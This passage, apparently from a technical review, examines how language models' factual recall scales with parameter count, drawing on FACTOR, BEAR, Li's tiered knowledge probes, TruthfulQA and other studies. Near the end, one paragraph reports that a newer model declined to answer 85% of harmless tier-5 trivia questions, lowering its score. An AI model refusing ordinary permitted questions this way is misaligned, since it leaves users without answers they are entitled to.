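The 17 models came from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families and ranged from 110 million to 66 billion parameters. Larger models generally beat smaller ones in the same family. The paper gives figures only for some of the larger models and shows the smallest models' scores in a chart. On the Wikipedia items, OPT scored 46.6% at 2.7 billion parameters and 57.7% at 66 billion, a gain of 8 points per tenfold increase in size. The GPT-Neo family gained faster, from 46.3% at 2.7 billion to 53.5% at 6 billion and 58.0% at 20 billion.

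On the other two sets, the 66-billion OPT model scored highest on news, at 68.1%, and the 30-billion one scored highest on the experts' answers, at 55.9%. The expert set is so small that its margin of error is about 6 points, so a smaller model could easily come first by luck. Muhlgay and colleagues suggest that news was easier because a news article covers a specific event and its opening helps more in spotting the true continuation. The models may therefore have made some correct choices by using the passage rather than facts learned in training.

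The test's design may also make the smallest models look a little worse. To remove clumsy writing, the test excludes any altered sentence to which GPT-2 small assigned a much lower probability than the original. This would also have removed false statements that GPT-2 small could already tell from the true ones, and other small models would probably have got many of the same ones right.

FACTOR also shows that models that predict text about equally well can differ in factual accuracy. GPT-J, the 6-billion model in the GPT-Neo family, predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than the 66-billion OPT model, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 7.4 compared with 7.6. But its accuracy on the Wikipedia items was 4.2 points lower. Muhlgay and colleagues also had both models write their own continuations and checked them by hand. Among continuations that mentioned the relevant fact,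 24.8% of GPT-J's were true, compared with 38.8% of OPT's. This is limited evidence because it covers only two models, but it suggests that the advantage in forced choice carries over to what a model writes.

### Facts and grammar

Larger models are better at most things, so their higher scores on factual tests might only reflect a better command of the language. If so, scores on grammar tests should rise with model size about as fast as scores on factual tests.

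In Neurograf, grammar improved earlier than quiz accuracy as model size increased. Rotaru gave the models 100 Romanian sentence openings, each with a grammatical and an ungrammatical ending, and measured how much higher the per-token log-probability was for the grammatical ending. The average difference was 1.47 for the smallest model, 1.71 at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.78 at 6 billion. The grammatical ending was typically about 4.3 times as likely per token as the ungrammatical one in the smallest model and 5.9 times as likely in the largest. By 1.5 billion parameters, the models had made 77% of their total gain in grammar but only 54% of their gain on the quiz. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the grammar measure is a difference in log-probability and the quiz measure is an accuracy.

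Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, made a similar comparison with 23 models from seven families, ranging from 135 million to 32 billion parameters. For each tenfold increase in size, scores for internal factual knowledge, meaning facts the model must supply without a text to consult, rose by about 13.6 percentage points, while scores for linguistic competence rose by about 6.7 (slopes of 0.059 and 0.029 per unit of the natural logarithm of size). Size explained 81% of the variation in factual scores but only about half of the variation in linguistic scores.

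Both scores are averages of quite different tests. The factual score combines TriviaQA, a free recall trivia test, with three measures from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and on which larger models don't always do better. The linguistic score combines BLiMP, a grammar test, with tests of vocabulary and meaning, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The contrast is much sharper between TriviaQA and BLiMP alone. In BLiMP, models choose the grammatical sentence from a minimal pair, so chance is 50%.

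| Family | Parameters | TriviaQA | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 5.1% | 79.1% |
| | 1.7 billion | 38.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 12.7% | 81.8% |
| | 32 billion | 61.7% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 1.5 billion | 37.6% | 82.2% |
| | 32 billion | 73.6% | 81.2% |

On these pairs, a model with 135 million parameters scores within 4 points of one with 32 billion, although the smaller model can answer only one trivia question in twenty. The growth in the linguistic score comes mostly from the tests of meaning, where SmolLM2-135M averaged 41% and Qwen2.5-32B averaged 81%. Small models may fail these tests because they can't follow a question about two sentences, even if they understand both sentences.

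TriviaQA and BLiMP differ in task as well as subject, since TriviaQA requires the model to produce an answer while BLiMP only compares two sentences. If Hu and Frank are right about task demands, having to recall an answer would make small models look worse. Neurograf's tests don't have this difference, because both compare the probabilities of given answers, and accuracy still improved more on facts than on grammar.

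Accuracy on grammar doesn't always level off at such small sizes. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), which used minimal pairs in Quebec French, found that accuracy correlated strongly with the logarithm of size in models of up to about 72 billion parameters. One possible reason is that most models are trained on far less Quebec French than standard English, so even its grammar is relatively rare in their training data.

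### True-false judgements

The curves so far come from comparing the probabilities of answers or from free recall. Asking a model in words whether a statement is true gives less consistent results.

In an early study of size, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They turned multiple-choice questions into true-false ones by showing the model a question with a proposed answer and asking it to choose "(A) True" or "(B) False". Each question appeared once with the correct answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would average 50%. On questions from MMLU, accuracy rose with size, though the paper plots the results without giving exact figures.

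Kadavath and colleagues left out models below 800 million parameters because they "perform poorly" on many of the tests, so the study doesn't show how small a model can be and still make such judgements. These models may have done poorly partly because they had to reply with a letter, which was part of the problem for the Pythia models on science questions.

In another experiment, the four models judged answers that models of each size had written. Larger models were better judges, but every judge classified answers as right or wrong more accurately when small models had written them. Measured accuracy therefore depends on the source of the false answers as well as the size of the judge.

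Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results with models near 70 billion parameters in *Fair Fact-Checking*. They tested eight post-trained models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on the same 750 claims in English and seven other languages. The false claims replace the correct answer with a wrong one. They asked each model for a one-word verdict on each claim and compared the scores it gave to "TRUE" and "FALSE". They report AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

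| Model | English | Average of seven other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.857 | 0.740 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.834 | 0.704 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.878 | 0.838 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.888 | 0.866 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.860 | 0.833 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.885 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.875 | 0.861 |
| Llama 70B | 0.879 | 0.865 |

In English, size made almost no difference. Llama 70B's AUROC was 0.022 higher than Llama 3B's, which is less than the margin of error for a single AUROC of this size on 750 claims (about 0.026 either way). The larger Gemma model did slightly worse than the smaller one. Ahmad and colleagues compressed the two largest models to 4 bits per parameter, which may have slightly reduced their accuracy, but the 24- and 32-billion-parameter models were barely better.

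In the other languages, the gain was much larger. Llama's average rose from 0.740 to 0.865, and its accuracy from 67.1% to 75.2%. In Arabic, Llama 3B scored 0.523, which is close to guessing, while Llama 70B scored 0.851. Size alone doesn't guarantee a high score in Arabic, since DeepSeek 67B reached only 0.642.

Llama 3B judged most of the claims correctly in English, and the claims are the same in every language, so its trouble with Arabic can't be simply that it never learned the facts. The English curve may be flat because a 3-billion-parameter model can follow the question and has learned most of the facts in the test, which leaves little for extra parameters to improve. Accuracy would probably rise more steeply with size if the test included more obscure facts or models with only a few hundred million parameters.

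Accuracy appears to start rising at larger model sizes when the facts are harder. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models sort statements about local facts into three categories by how factual they were. The small models scored 33–36%, about what guessing would give, and accuracy rose with size from there. How steep the accuracy curve looks therefore depends partly on which facts and model sizes are tested.

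### Within families and between them

The table below collects the main results. The last column is the difference between the two scores divided by the number of tenfold steps between the two sizes, so the figure for Neurograf is 18.5, not the 19.6 from the fitted line. The column is blank where the larger model has less than five times as many parameters as the smaller, because a rate calculated over such a small range is unreliable. For FACTOR, the smaller model is the smallest one whose score the paper gives as a number.

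| Test | Items | Options and chance level | Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian quiz (Rotaru) | 1,000 | 4 options, 25% | Neurograf | 160M: 35.9% | 6B: 65.0% | 18.5 points |
| BEAR (Wiland and colleagues) | 7,731 | about 23 options, 4.7% | GPT-2 | 137M: 13.5% | 1.6B: 26.2% | 11.9 points |
| | | | OPT | 125M: 16.4% | 30B: 47.9% | 13.2 points |
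| | | | Llama 2 | 7B: 62.4% | 13B: 66.9% | |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia (Muhlgay and colleagues) | 2,994 | 4 options, 25% | GPT-Neo | 2.7B: 46.3% | 20B: 58.0% | 13.5 points |
| | | | OPT | 2.7B: 46.6% | 66B: 57.7% | 8.0 points |
| TriviaQA (Collado-Montañez and colleagues) | – | free recall, near 0% | Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 12.7% | 32B: 61.7% | 26.9 points |
| | | | OLMo-2 | 1.5B: 37.6% | 32B: 73.6% | 26.9 points |
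| True-false claims, English (Ahmad and colleagues) | 750 | AUROC, 0.5 | Llama | 3B: 0.857 | 70B: 0.879 | 0.016 |
| True-false claims, seven other languages | 750 | AUROC, 0.5 | Llama | 3B: 0.740 | 70B: 0.865 | 0.091 |

None of these studies uses one test across the full range from 100 million to 70 billion parameters. FACTOR comes closest, since the OPT models it tests range from 125 million to 66 billion, but all of its models date from 2022 or earlier. The newer studies each cover part of the range, with different questions and scoring methods.

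In every family in the table, the larger model scores higher. The rates differ widely, though some of that comes from the format. A model that knows none of the answers still scores 25% with four options, which leaves only 75 points for knowledge to add. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its expected score is then k + (1 − k)/4, so one can work backwards from the score to k:

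k = (score − 25%) / 75%

For Neurograf, this correction gives 14.5% for the smallest model and 53.3% for the largest, a gain of 24.6 points per tenfold increase in parameters. That is close to the 26.9 points on TriviaQA, where guessing hardly helps. The formula is crude because a model can know enough to rule out one option but not the others. The correction also doesn't explain everything, since applying it with BEAR's chance level raises OPT's rate only from 13.2 to 13.9 points.

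Model family can affect accuracy more than a tenfold increase in size. At about 7 billion parameters, BEAR accuracy was 43.8% for OPT, 62.4% for Llama 2, 63.7% for Gemma and 65.4% for Mistral. The 21.6-point gap between OPT and Mistral is larger than OPT's gain from 1.3 to 30 billion parameters. At OPT's average rate of improvement, an OPT model would need about 40 times as many parameters to match Mistral. Gemma's 2-billion-parameter model scored 51.5%, higher than OPT's 30-billion-parameter model. Wiland and colleagues note that recent models generally did better than older ones of the same size.

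The best model family can also depend on which facts are tested. In FACTOR, OPT did best on news and GPT-Neo on Wikipedia, probably because of differences in their training text. Rotaru found a similar split between Neurograf and RoLlama2-7B, a version of Llama 2 with further training in Romanian. On the quiz's questions about the wider world, RoLlama2-7B scored 69.5% and the 3.2-billion-parameter Neurograf model scored 66.3%. On questions specific to Romania, RoLlama2-7B, which has more than twice as many parameters, scored 53.1% and the Neurograf model scored 67.4%.

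Some gaps between model families may come far more from how the models phrase their answers than from what they know. Among 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 scored 62.6% on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 50.4% and Falcon3 11.1%. Falcon3 did well on TruthfulQA, so it probably scored low on TriviaQA because it doesn't phrase its answers in the form the scoring program expects.

When a chart mixes model families, differences between the families can look like an effect of size. In BEAR, accuracy rises from 13.5% for the smallest GPT-2 to 66.9% for Llama 2 13B, an apparent gain of 27 points per tenfold increase in parameters. This is more than twice the rate within either GPT-2 or OPT.

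## Why accuracy grows with the logarithm of parameter count

When accuracy grows with the logarithm of parameter count, each tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of points. Going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters improves accuracy as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion, although the second step adds 100 times as many parameters. Neurograf's quiz scores followed roughly this pattern, rising 19.6 points per tenfold increase. The usual explanation is that some facts appear in text far more often than others, and larger models retain rarer ones.

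### How rare a fact a model can retain

Text repeats a few facts constantly and mentions most facts hardly at all. If one ranks facts from the most to the least mentioned, the frequency of the fact at rank k roughly follows a power law, where C and a are constants:

f(k) = C / k^a

With a = 1, the fact at rank 1,000 comes up ten times as often as the fact at rank 10,000. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a = 1.23, using 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works.

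A small model can't retain everything, and training favours whatever helps most in predicting text. Knowing that Warsaw is the capital of Poland helps every time a page mentions it, while the founding year of a village museum may come up only once or twice in the whole training text. A model should therefore retain facts that appear often enough and miss most of the rarer ones.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) measured how often facts must appear in the training text for a model to retain them. The training text was 1% synthetic biographies and 99% web pages. The 10,000 biographies were divided into 100 groups, each appearing at a different frequency. The paper ordered the groups from most to least common and defined a model's threshold as the frequency of the first group on which its accuracy fell below 80%. The threshold was proportional to N^−1.152,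 where N is the model's parameter count, so a model ten times larger could retain facts about 14 times rarer.

The paper's theory had predicted an exponent of 1.283, which is fairly close. According to the theory, parameters used to store a rare fact aren't available for predicting ordinary text. In these models, the part of the prediction error on web pages that depends on size fell in proportion to N^−0.283. The benefit of one more parameter is the derivative of that, so it falls in proportion to N^−1.283. The benefit of storing a fact depends on how often it comes up, so as the benefit of using parameters for ordinary text shrinks, rarer facts become worth storing.

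Smith and colleagues reach a similar threshold by starting from superposition, the overlap that occurs because a network has to represent far more facts than it has dimensions. Overlapping facts interfere with one another, and in a network with n usable dimensions, the typical interference between two facts is about 1/√n. A fact's signal grows with its frequency in training, and the model recalls the fact only if the signal exceeds the interference. More parameters mean more dimensions and less interference, so larger models can recall rarer facts. Smith and colleagues present this argument as motivation for their formula, not as a proof, because they couldn't check its assumptions individually.

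The two power laws together give the number of facts a model retains. If the threshold falls in proportion to N^−c, the rank of the rarest retained fact is proportional to

N^(c/a)

With c = 1.15 and a = 1.23, a model ten times larger retains about 8.6 times as many facts. This figure is only an illustration, because the two exponents come from different material. At that rate, the number of retained facts grows almost in proportion to model size, much faster than logarithmically.

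The logarithm comes from how tests sample facts. Suppose there are 10 million facts, and the fact at rank k has 10 million / k mentions. A test draws a fifth of its questions from facts with at least 10,000 mentions, a fifth from those with 1,000 to 10,000, and so on down to facts with fewer than 10. If a model with 100 million parameters retains facts with at least 10,000 mentions, and the threshold falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in size, the results are:

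| Parameters | Mentions needed | Facts retained | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 10,000 | 40% |
| 10 billion | 100 | 100,000 | 60% |
| 100 billion | 10 | 1 million | 80% |

Each step up in model size multiplies the number of retained facts by ten but covers only another fifth of the questions. If the test drew evenly from all 10 million facts, coverage would instead rise from 0.01% for the smallest model to 10% for the largest.

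Nobody writes quizzes that way, because almost every question would be obscure. If quiz writers chose facts roughly in proportion to how often people mention them, the result would again be a straight line. When a is 1, the facts ranked 100 to 1,000 have about as many mentions in total as those ranked 1,000 to 10,000, so each range supplies about the same number of questions. This may be why accuracy on ordinary trivia tests also grows roughly logarithmically.

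### From S-shaped curves to a straight line

In practice, a model retains some facts below its threshold and misses some above it, depending on chance and on how clearly the text states them. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) therefore models the probability of a correct answer as a smooth function of how often the fact appeared in training. The method works with groups of facts, so it doesn't require deciding exactly when a model has learned any particular fact.

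For facts of similar rarity, accuracy traces an S-shaped curve as models grow. It stays near zero while the models are too small, rises steeply around the size at which they begin to retain such facts, and levels off once they retain nearly all of them. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, describes accuracy at each level of rarity with the logistic function:

accuracy = L / (1 + e^(−s(log N − m)))

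Here L is the highest accuracy the curve reaches, m is the value of log N at which accuracy is half of L, and s sets how steep the rise is. Rarer facts have a larger m, which shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape.

The next table uses invented curves for five levels of rarity. Each curve has a ceiling of 100%, and the halfway points are 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion, 100 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. A model ten times larger than the halfway point answers 91% of the questions at that level, and one ten times smaller answers 9%.

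| Parameters | Very common | Common | Uncommon | Rare | Very rare | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 1 billion | 91% | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0% | 30% |
| 10 billion | 99% | 91% | 50% | 9% | 1% | 50% |
| 100 billion | 100% | 99% | 91% | 50% | 9% | 70% |
| 1,000 billion | 100% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 50% | 88% |

Mean accuracy rises in nearly equal steps of 18, 20, 20 and 18 points because, as accuracy at one level flattens out, accuracy at the next is rising. No single column is close to a straight line. Accuracy on uncommon facts, for example, rises by 8 points, then by 41 twice, and then by 8 again. The mean would flatten beyond both ends of the table, where the test has no easier or harder questions.

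### Seven tiers of rarity

Li built a test on this principle, with 1,400 questions in seven equal tiers. The first tier includes "What is the capital of Norway?" and the seventh includes a question about which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada). The test uses free recall, so each model writes a short answer, which another language model marks. The overall score is the mean of the seven tier scores.

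Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1,600 billion parameters, the best-fitting line is

score = 24.2% + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The line accounts for 91% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.91). Li also left out each model in turn, refitted the line and used the omitted model's score to estimate its size. The median error was a factor of 1.48.

The gap between 135 million and 70 billion parameters is a factor of 519, or 2.7 tenfold steps. At 15.9 points each, that makes about 43 points, with the line rising from 10.4% to 53.5%. The actual scores of two models at these sizes are close to it, 12.5% for SmolLM2-135M and 52.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. Their scores on each tier show the S-shaped curves starting one after another:

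| Model | Tier 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 48% | 23% | 9% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87% | 60% | 13% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | 88% | 31% | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 96% | 51% | 26% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 99% | 81% | 57% | 22% | 5% | 2% | 52.2% |

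From 1 to 3 billion parameters, accuracy rises most in tier 2. From 8 to 70 billion, the gains are in tiers 3 to 5, because accuracy in tier 2 is already close to its maximum. Over all 93 models, a tenfold increase in size raises accuracy by 7.2 points in tier 1, 29.7 in tier 4 and 2.2 in tier 7. The average gain over the seven tiers is 15.9 points.

The straight line comes partly from the test's design. Li sorted the questions with six landmark models of increasing size, starting with Qwen2.5 0.5B, and put a question in tier 3, for example, if the third landmark answered it and the second didn't. The five landmarks with known sizes are very roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and every tier has the same number of questions. Li attributes the logarithm to the facts themselves, arguing that the number of facts above a power-law cutoff grows logarithmically. That number actually grows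 as a power of the cutoff, so the equal-sized tiers must account for much of the straight line. But the design didn't guarantee that models from 19 developers would fall so close to one line.

The line is less reliable for small models than for large ones. SmolLM2-360M scored 28.4%, more than Llama 3.2 1B, and its 18% in tier 7 is nine times Llama 3.1 70B's score. It can't plausibly have retained more of the obscure facts in that tier than the 70B model. Half of the tier 7 questions ask for a computer scientist's research field and a piece of work, and naming the right field alone earns half a point. A small model can earn many half points by guessing a common field every time, while a model that answers that it doesn't know gets nothing.

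Li's results also suggest that accuracy depends on how often text states the particular fact rather than on how famous its subject is. Text that mentions a famous bridge, for example, always gives its name but seldom the year it opened. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of those about founding years. For subjects with articles in one to five editions, the figures were 30% and 26%.

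### Little change over time at a fixed size

Newer models didn't clearly do better than older ones of the same size. Li fitted scores to size and release date for 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, the score rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The interval includes zero, but also a gain of almost 4 points a year. By comparison, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size.

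Li's explanation is that developers can find ways for a model to reason with fewer parameters, but can do little to reduce the number needed to store an arbitrary fact. A model can't work out a museum's founding year from general principles, so it has to store the year. This would also explain why scores on SimpleQA, another test of short factual answers, show almost no improvement over time for models of a given size, although that comparison covers only ten models.

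BEAR seems to show the opposite, since Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored far above an OPT model of about the same size. But OPT dates from 2022, so it isn't among Li's models. Developers may have made large gains before late 2023, as they began to train small models on much more text, and smaller gains since.

### Errors in the questions and the scoring

In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence re-examined the first version of Li's paper and flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or paired with a wrong answer. Of these, 86 asked about a researcher who shared a name with another, and 45 asked about a place or other subject with a common name. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons. The answer key gave Keokradong as the highest peak in Bangladesh,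 but more recent surveys have found it to be lower than Saka Haphong.

They also found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although according to the paper these scores could fall below zero. The first version subtracted a point for every wrong answer. The floor at zero helped small models most, because they guess more often on questions they can't answer correctly. Without it, the average score of models below 1 billion parameters dropped from about 0.05 to −0.39, and R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815.

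The effect was largest on Li's estimates of the sizes of unpublished models, which use the line to infer parameter count from accuracy. Removing the floor and the flagged questions lowered the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence take this drop as a sign that such estimates are unreliable, not as evidence of the model's true size.

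Accuracy still rose by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in parameter count in every reasonable subset of models, and newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size.

The figures above come from the revised version, in which Li stopped subtracting points for wrong answers, so no score can be negative. Li also removed 89 faulty questions, which raised R² from 0.900 to 0.910. Li treated a shared name as a fault only if the other researcher had at least 100 citations. Benjamin and Lawrence had used a minimum of 50, so some of the questions they flagged are probably still in the test.

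Correcting the questions therefore changed little, but the scoring rule has a large effect. If each wrong answer loses a point and scores can be negative, the slope is 29.5 points per tenfold increase in parameter count instead of 15.9. A slope can only be interpreted together with the test and scoring rule used to measure it.

### Scholarly references

Smith and colleagues tested the effects of size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from energy, which has 8.6 million works in OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32. An automated service called SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year and other details with real publications. A quality score from 0 to 1 combines the accuracy of these details with the reference's relevance to the topic.

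Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four researchers checked it against human judgements. Its results matched those judgements 94.4% of the time, and it never passed a reference the human raters had judged fake.

For the 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the fitted formula is

quality = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The formula gives these values:

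| Parameters | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 10 billion | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 100 billion | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The formula accounts for 60% of the variation across the 384 combinations of model and topic, while size alone accounts for 42%. Within individual model families, straight-line fits of quality to the logarithm of size have an R² of 0.74 to 0.94, but each family has only three to six models, and a line can easily fit three points well by chance.

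According to the formula, a tenfold increase in parameters offsets about a 1,650-fold drop in the number of works on a topic. In the experiment with synthetic biographies, it offset only about a 14-fold drop in how often facts appeared. The two figures aren't comparable, because a new paper on a topic mostly adds new facts instead of repeating old ones. The number of works is therefore a poor measure of how often any one reference appeared in a model's training data.

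The real papers that larger models recall tend to have fewer citations, a more direct sign that these models recall rarer facts. The median citation count was 2,419 for real papers recalled by Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for those recalled by the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, the median fell by about 55% with each tenfold increase in size. The threshold account predicts this decline, assuming that training text mentions highly cited papers more often.

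The smallest models were on the flat floor of the curve, where they filled in a template instead of recalling anything. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B was also near the floor, at 0.054, so where the floor ends doesn't depend on size alone. Because its smallest model started so low, the Qwen family appeared to gain 37 points per tenfold increase in parameter count, compared with 22 to 24 in the other three families.

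The smallest model in this study has 1 billion parameters. Extrapolated to 100 million parameters, the formula gives a quality of 0.02 even for a topic with a million works. All models below a billion parameters would probably score about the same on a test this hard, so their scores wouldn't show whether they had learned any easier facts.

### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts: the total and the number active for each token. Some of its layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses 37 billion for each token. The active parameters determine how much computation each token takes.

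Total parameters should matter more than active parameters for recalling facts. A prompt about Poland and a prompt about chemistry can activate different experts, so facts held in any expert are available when needed, even though most experts are inactive at any given moment. This fits Li's results, in which total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores among 41 mixture-of-experts models, and active parameters for 41%.

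Benjamin and Lawrence point out that the gap between these figures is partly an artefact. Most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, which is too narrow a range to explain much of the variation in accuracy. In the first version of Li's test, estimates of a model's size from its score were only about 13% less accurate for active parameters than for total parameters.

Comparing mixture-of-experts models with dense ones avoids this problem. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Li's line for dense models predicts a score of 48% at 37 billion parameters and 67% at 671 billion, and DeepSeek V3 scored 68.8%. The prediction at 671 billion is an extrapolation, because few dense models are larger than about 120 billion, but the score is far too high for a model that could use only the facts stored in 37 billion parameters.

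Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. On Li's test it scored 44.8%, between the dense Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters (42.2%) and 32 billion (46.6%). In the study by Smith and colleagues it had a quality of 0.195, again between the 8-billion (0.054) and 32-billion (0.285) models.

It is unclear whether a mixture-of-experts model knows as much as a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Li found that it scores 2 to 4 points higher, while Smith and colleagues found that it does worse. Meta's Llama 4 Scout is one clear exception to the general trend. It has 109 billion parameters in total but scored below the dense Llama 3.1 70B in both studies. It also came second to last of 20 models in a third free recall test, in which Giordano and Razniewski (2026, *Beyond Questions*) asked models to state what they knew about 500 subjects from Wikipedia.

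### What carries over to forced choice

The frequency threshold should apply to any test of facts, since it concerns what a model retains and not how a researcher asks about it. The slope doesn't carry over unchanged, because a forced choice between two statements starts at 50% and not at zero. If one allows for guessing as in the correction of Neurograf's scores, then

pair accuracy = 50% + ½ × share of facts recalled

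If a model guesses whenever it can't recall a fact, its accuracy at picking the true statement from a pair rises half as fast as its recall. On Li's line, recall rises from 10.4% at 135 million parameters to 53.5% at 70 billion, or 15.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters. Pair accuracy would therefore rise from about 55% to 77%, or about 8 points per tenfold increase. With four options instead of two, accuracy would rise by about 12 points per tenfold increase.

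These figures are probably too low for real forced-choice tests, since a model can often pick out an answer that it couldn't produce. This moves the halfway point of each S-shaped curve to a smaller model size. The slope for Neurograf's four-option quiz is steeper than 12 points, which is consistent with this shift, but the quiz may also contain more facts at the levels of rarity that its models were just beginning to retain.

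Refusals can also lower scores on Li's test, but not on a forced choice scored by probabilities, where the model doesn't have to write an answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's test, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. The newer model declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older one, so much of the drop may reflect caution rather than lost knowledge.

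In either format, the shape of the accuracy curve depends on the mix of common and rare facts. A set of true-false pairs about the capitals of large countries covers only one level of rarity, so accuracy should follow a single S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In Li's first tier, free recall was 87% at 1 billion parameters and only 99% at 70 billion. On pairs that easy, nearly all of the improvement would occur below 1 billion parameters.

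## Common misconceptions, where larger models can do worse

If larger models retain more of what text repeats, they should do better on facts only where the text is usually accurate. But people often write that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, or that a goldfish remembers things for three seconds. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built a test, *TruthfulQA*, from misconceptions like these and found that larger models generally did worse on it than smaller ones.

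### The original results

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues chose questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. In the main test, a model writes a full-sentence answer. A human judge then marks it without knowing which model wrote it. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful. It is informative if it helps to settle the question. A person with internet access gave truthful answers to 94% of the questions they tried, and 87% of their answers were both truthful and informative.

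The table shows the smallest and largest models in each of the four families tested. The families include GPT-3, which is OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, and UnifiedQA, which was trained further on question answering. The last column gives the share of informative answers that were also truthful.

| Family | Parameters | Truthful | Informative | Both | Truthful share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
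| GPT-3 | 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| | 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% | 19% |
| | 6 billion | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% | 20% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 35.4% | 68.8% | 12.4% | 18% |
| | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 89.8% | 20.8% | 23% |
| UnifiedQA | 60 million | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% | 16% |
| | 2.8 billion | 54.0% | 64.5% | 19.1% | 30% |

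Lin and colleagues found that the largest GPT-Neo/J model was truthful 17 percentage points less often than the smallest, a pattern they call inverse scaling. They describe the smallest model as 60 times smaller, though the rounded parameter counts give a ratio closer to 50.

Much of the small models' truthfulness came from uninformative answers. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the true but useless answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. From the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, the share of answers that were truthful but uninformative fell from 22.8% to 2.2%, while the share that were both truthful and informative rose by 4 percentage points. About a fifth of the informative answers were true for both the smallest and largest models in the GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J families. In the other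 two families, that share rose with size.

In a multiple-choice version, models can't gain an advantage by saying little. The model assigns a probability to each of a set of true and false answers, and its score is the share of the total probability given to the true ones. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo/J model still did 12% worse than the 125-million-parameter one. No model did significantly better than random guessing, and most did worse.

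A model that assigns every answer about the same probability scores near chance, and a model scores well below chance only if it systematically assigns higher probability to false answers. The small models therefore probably scored higher because they had learned fewer of the misconceptions, rather than more of the true answers.

The wording of the answers may also have lowered the scores. According to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be longer and more hedged, while its false ones are short and direct. Longer answers usually have lower total probability, so this would put the true answers at a disadvantage. But it would affect models of every size, so it doesn't readily explain why larger models did worse.

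### Imitation or a trap for GPT-3

Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models do worse because they are better at imitating their training text, including its errors. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if the training distribution makes it likely. Larger models should make fewer mistakes that come from learning the text badly, such as wrong multiplication, but produce more imitative falsehoods.

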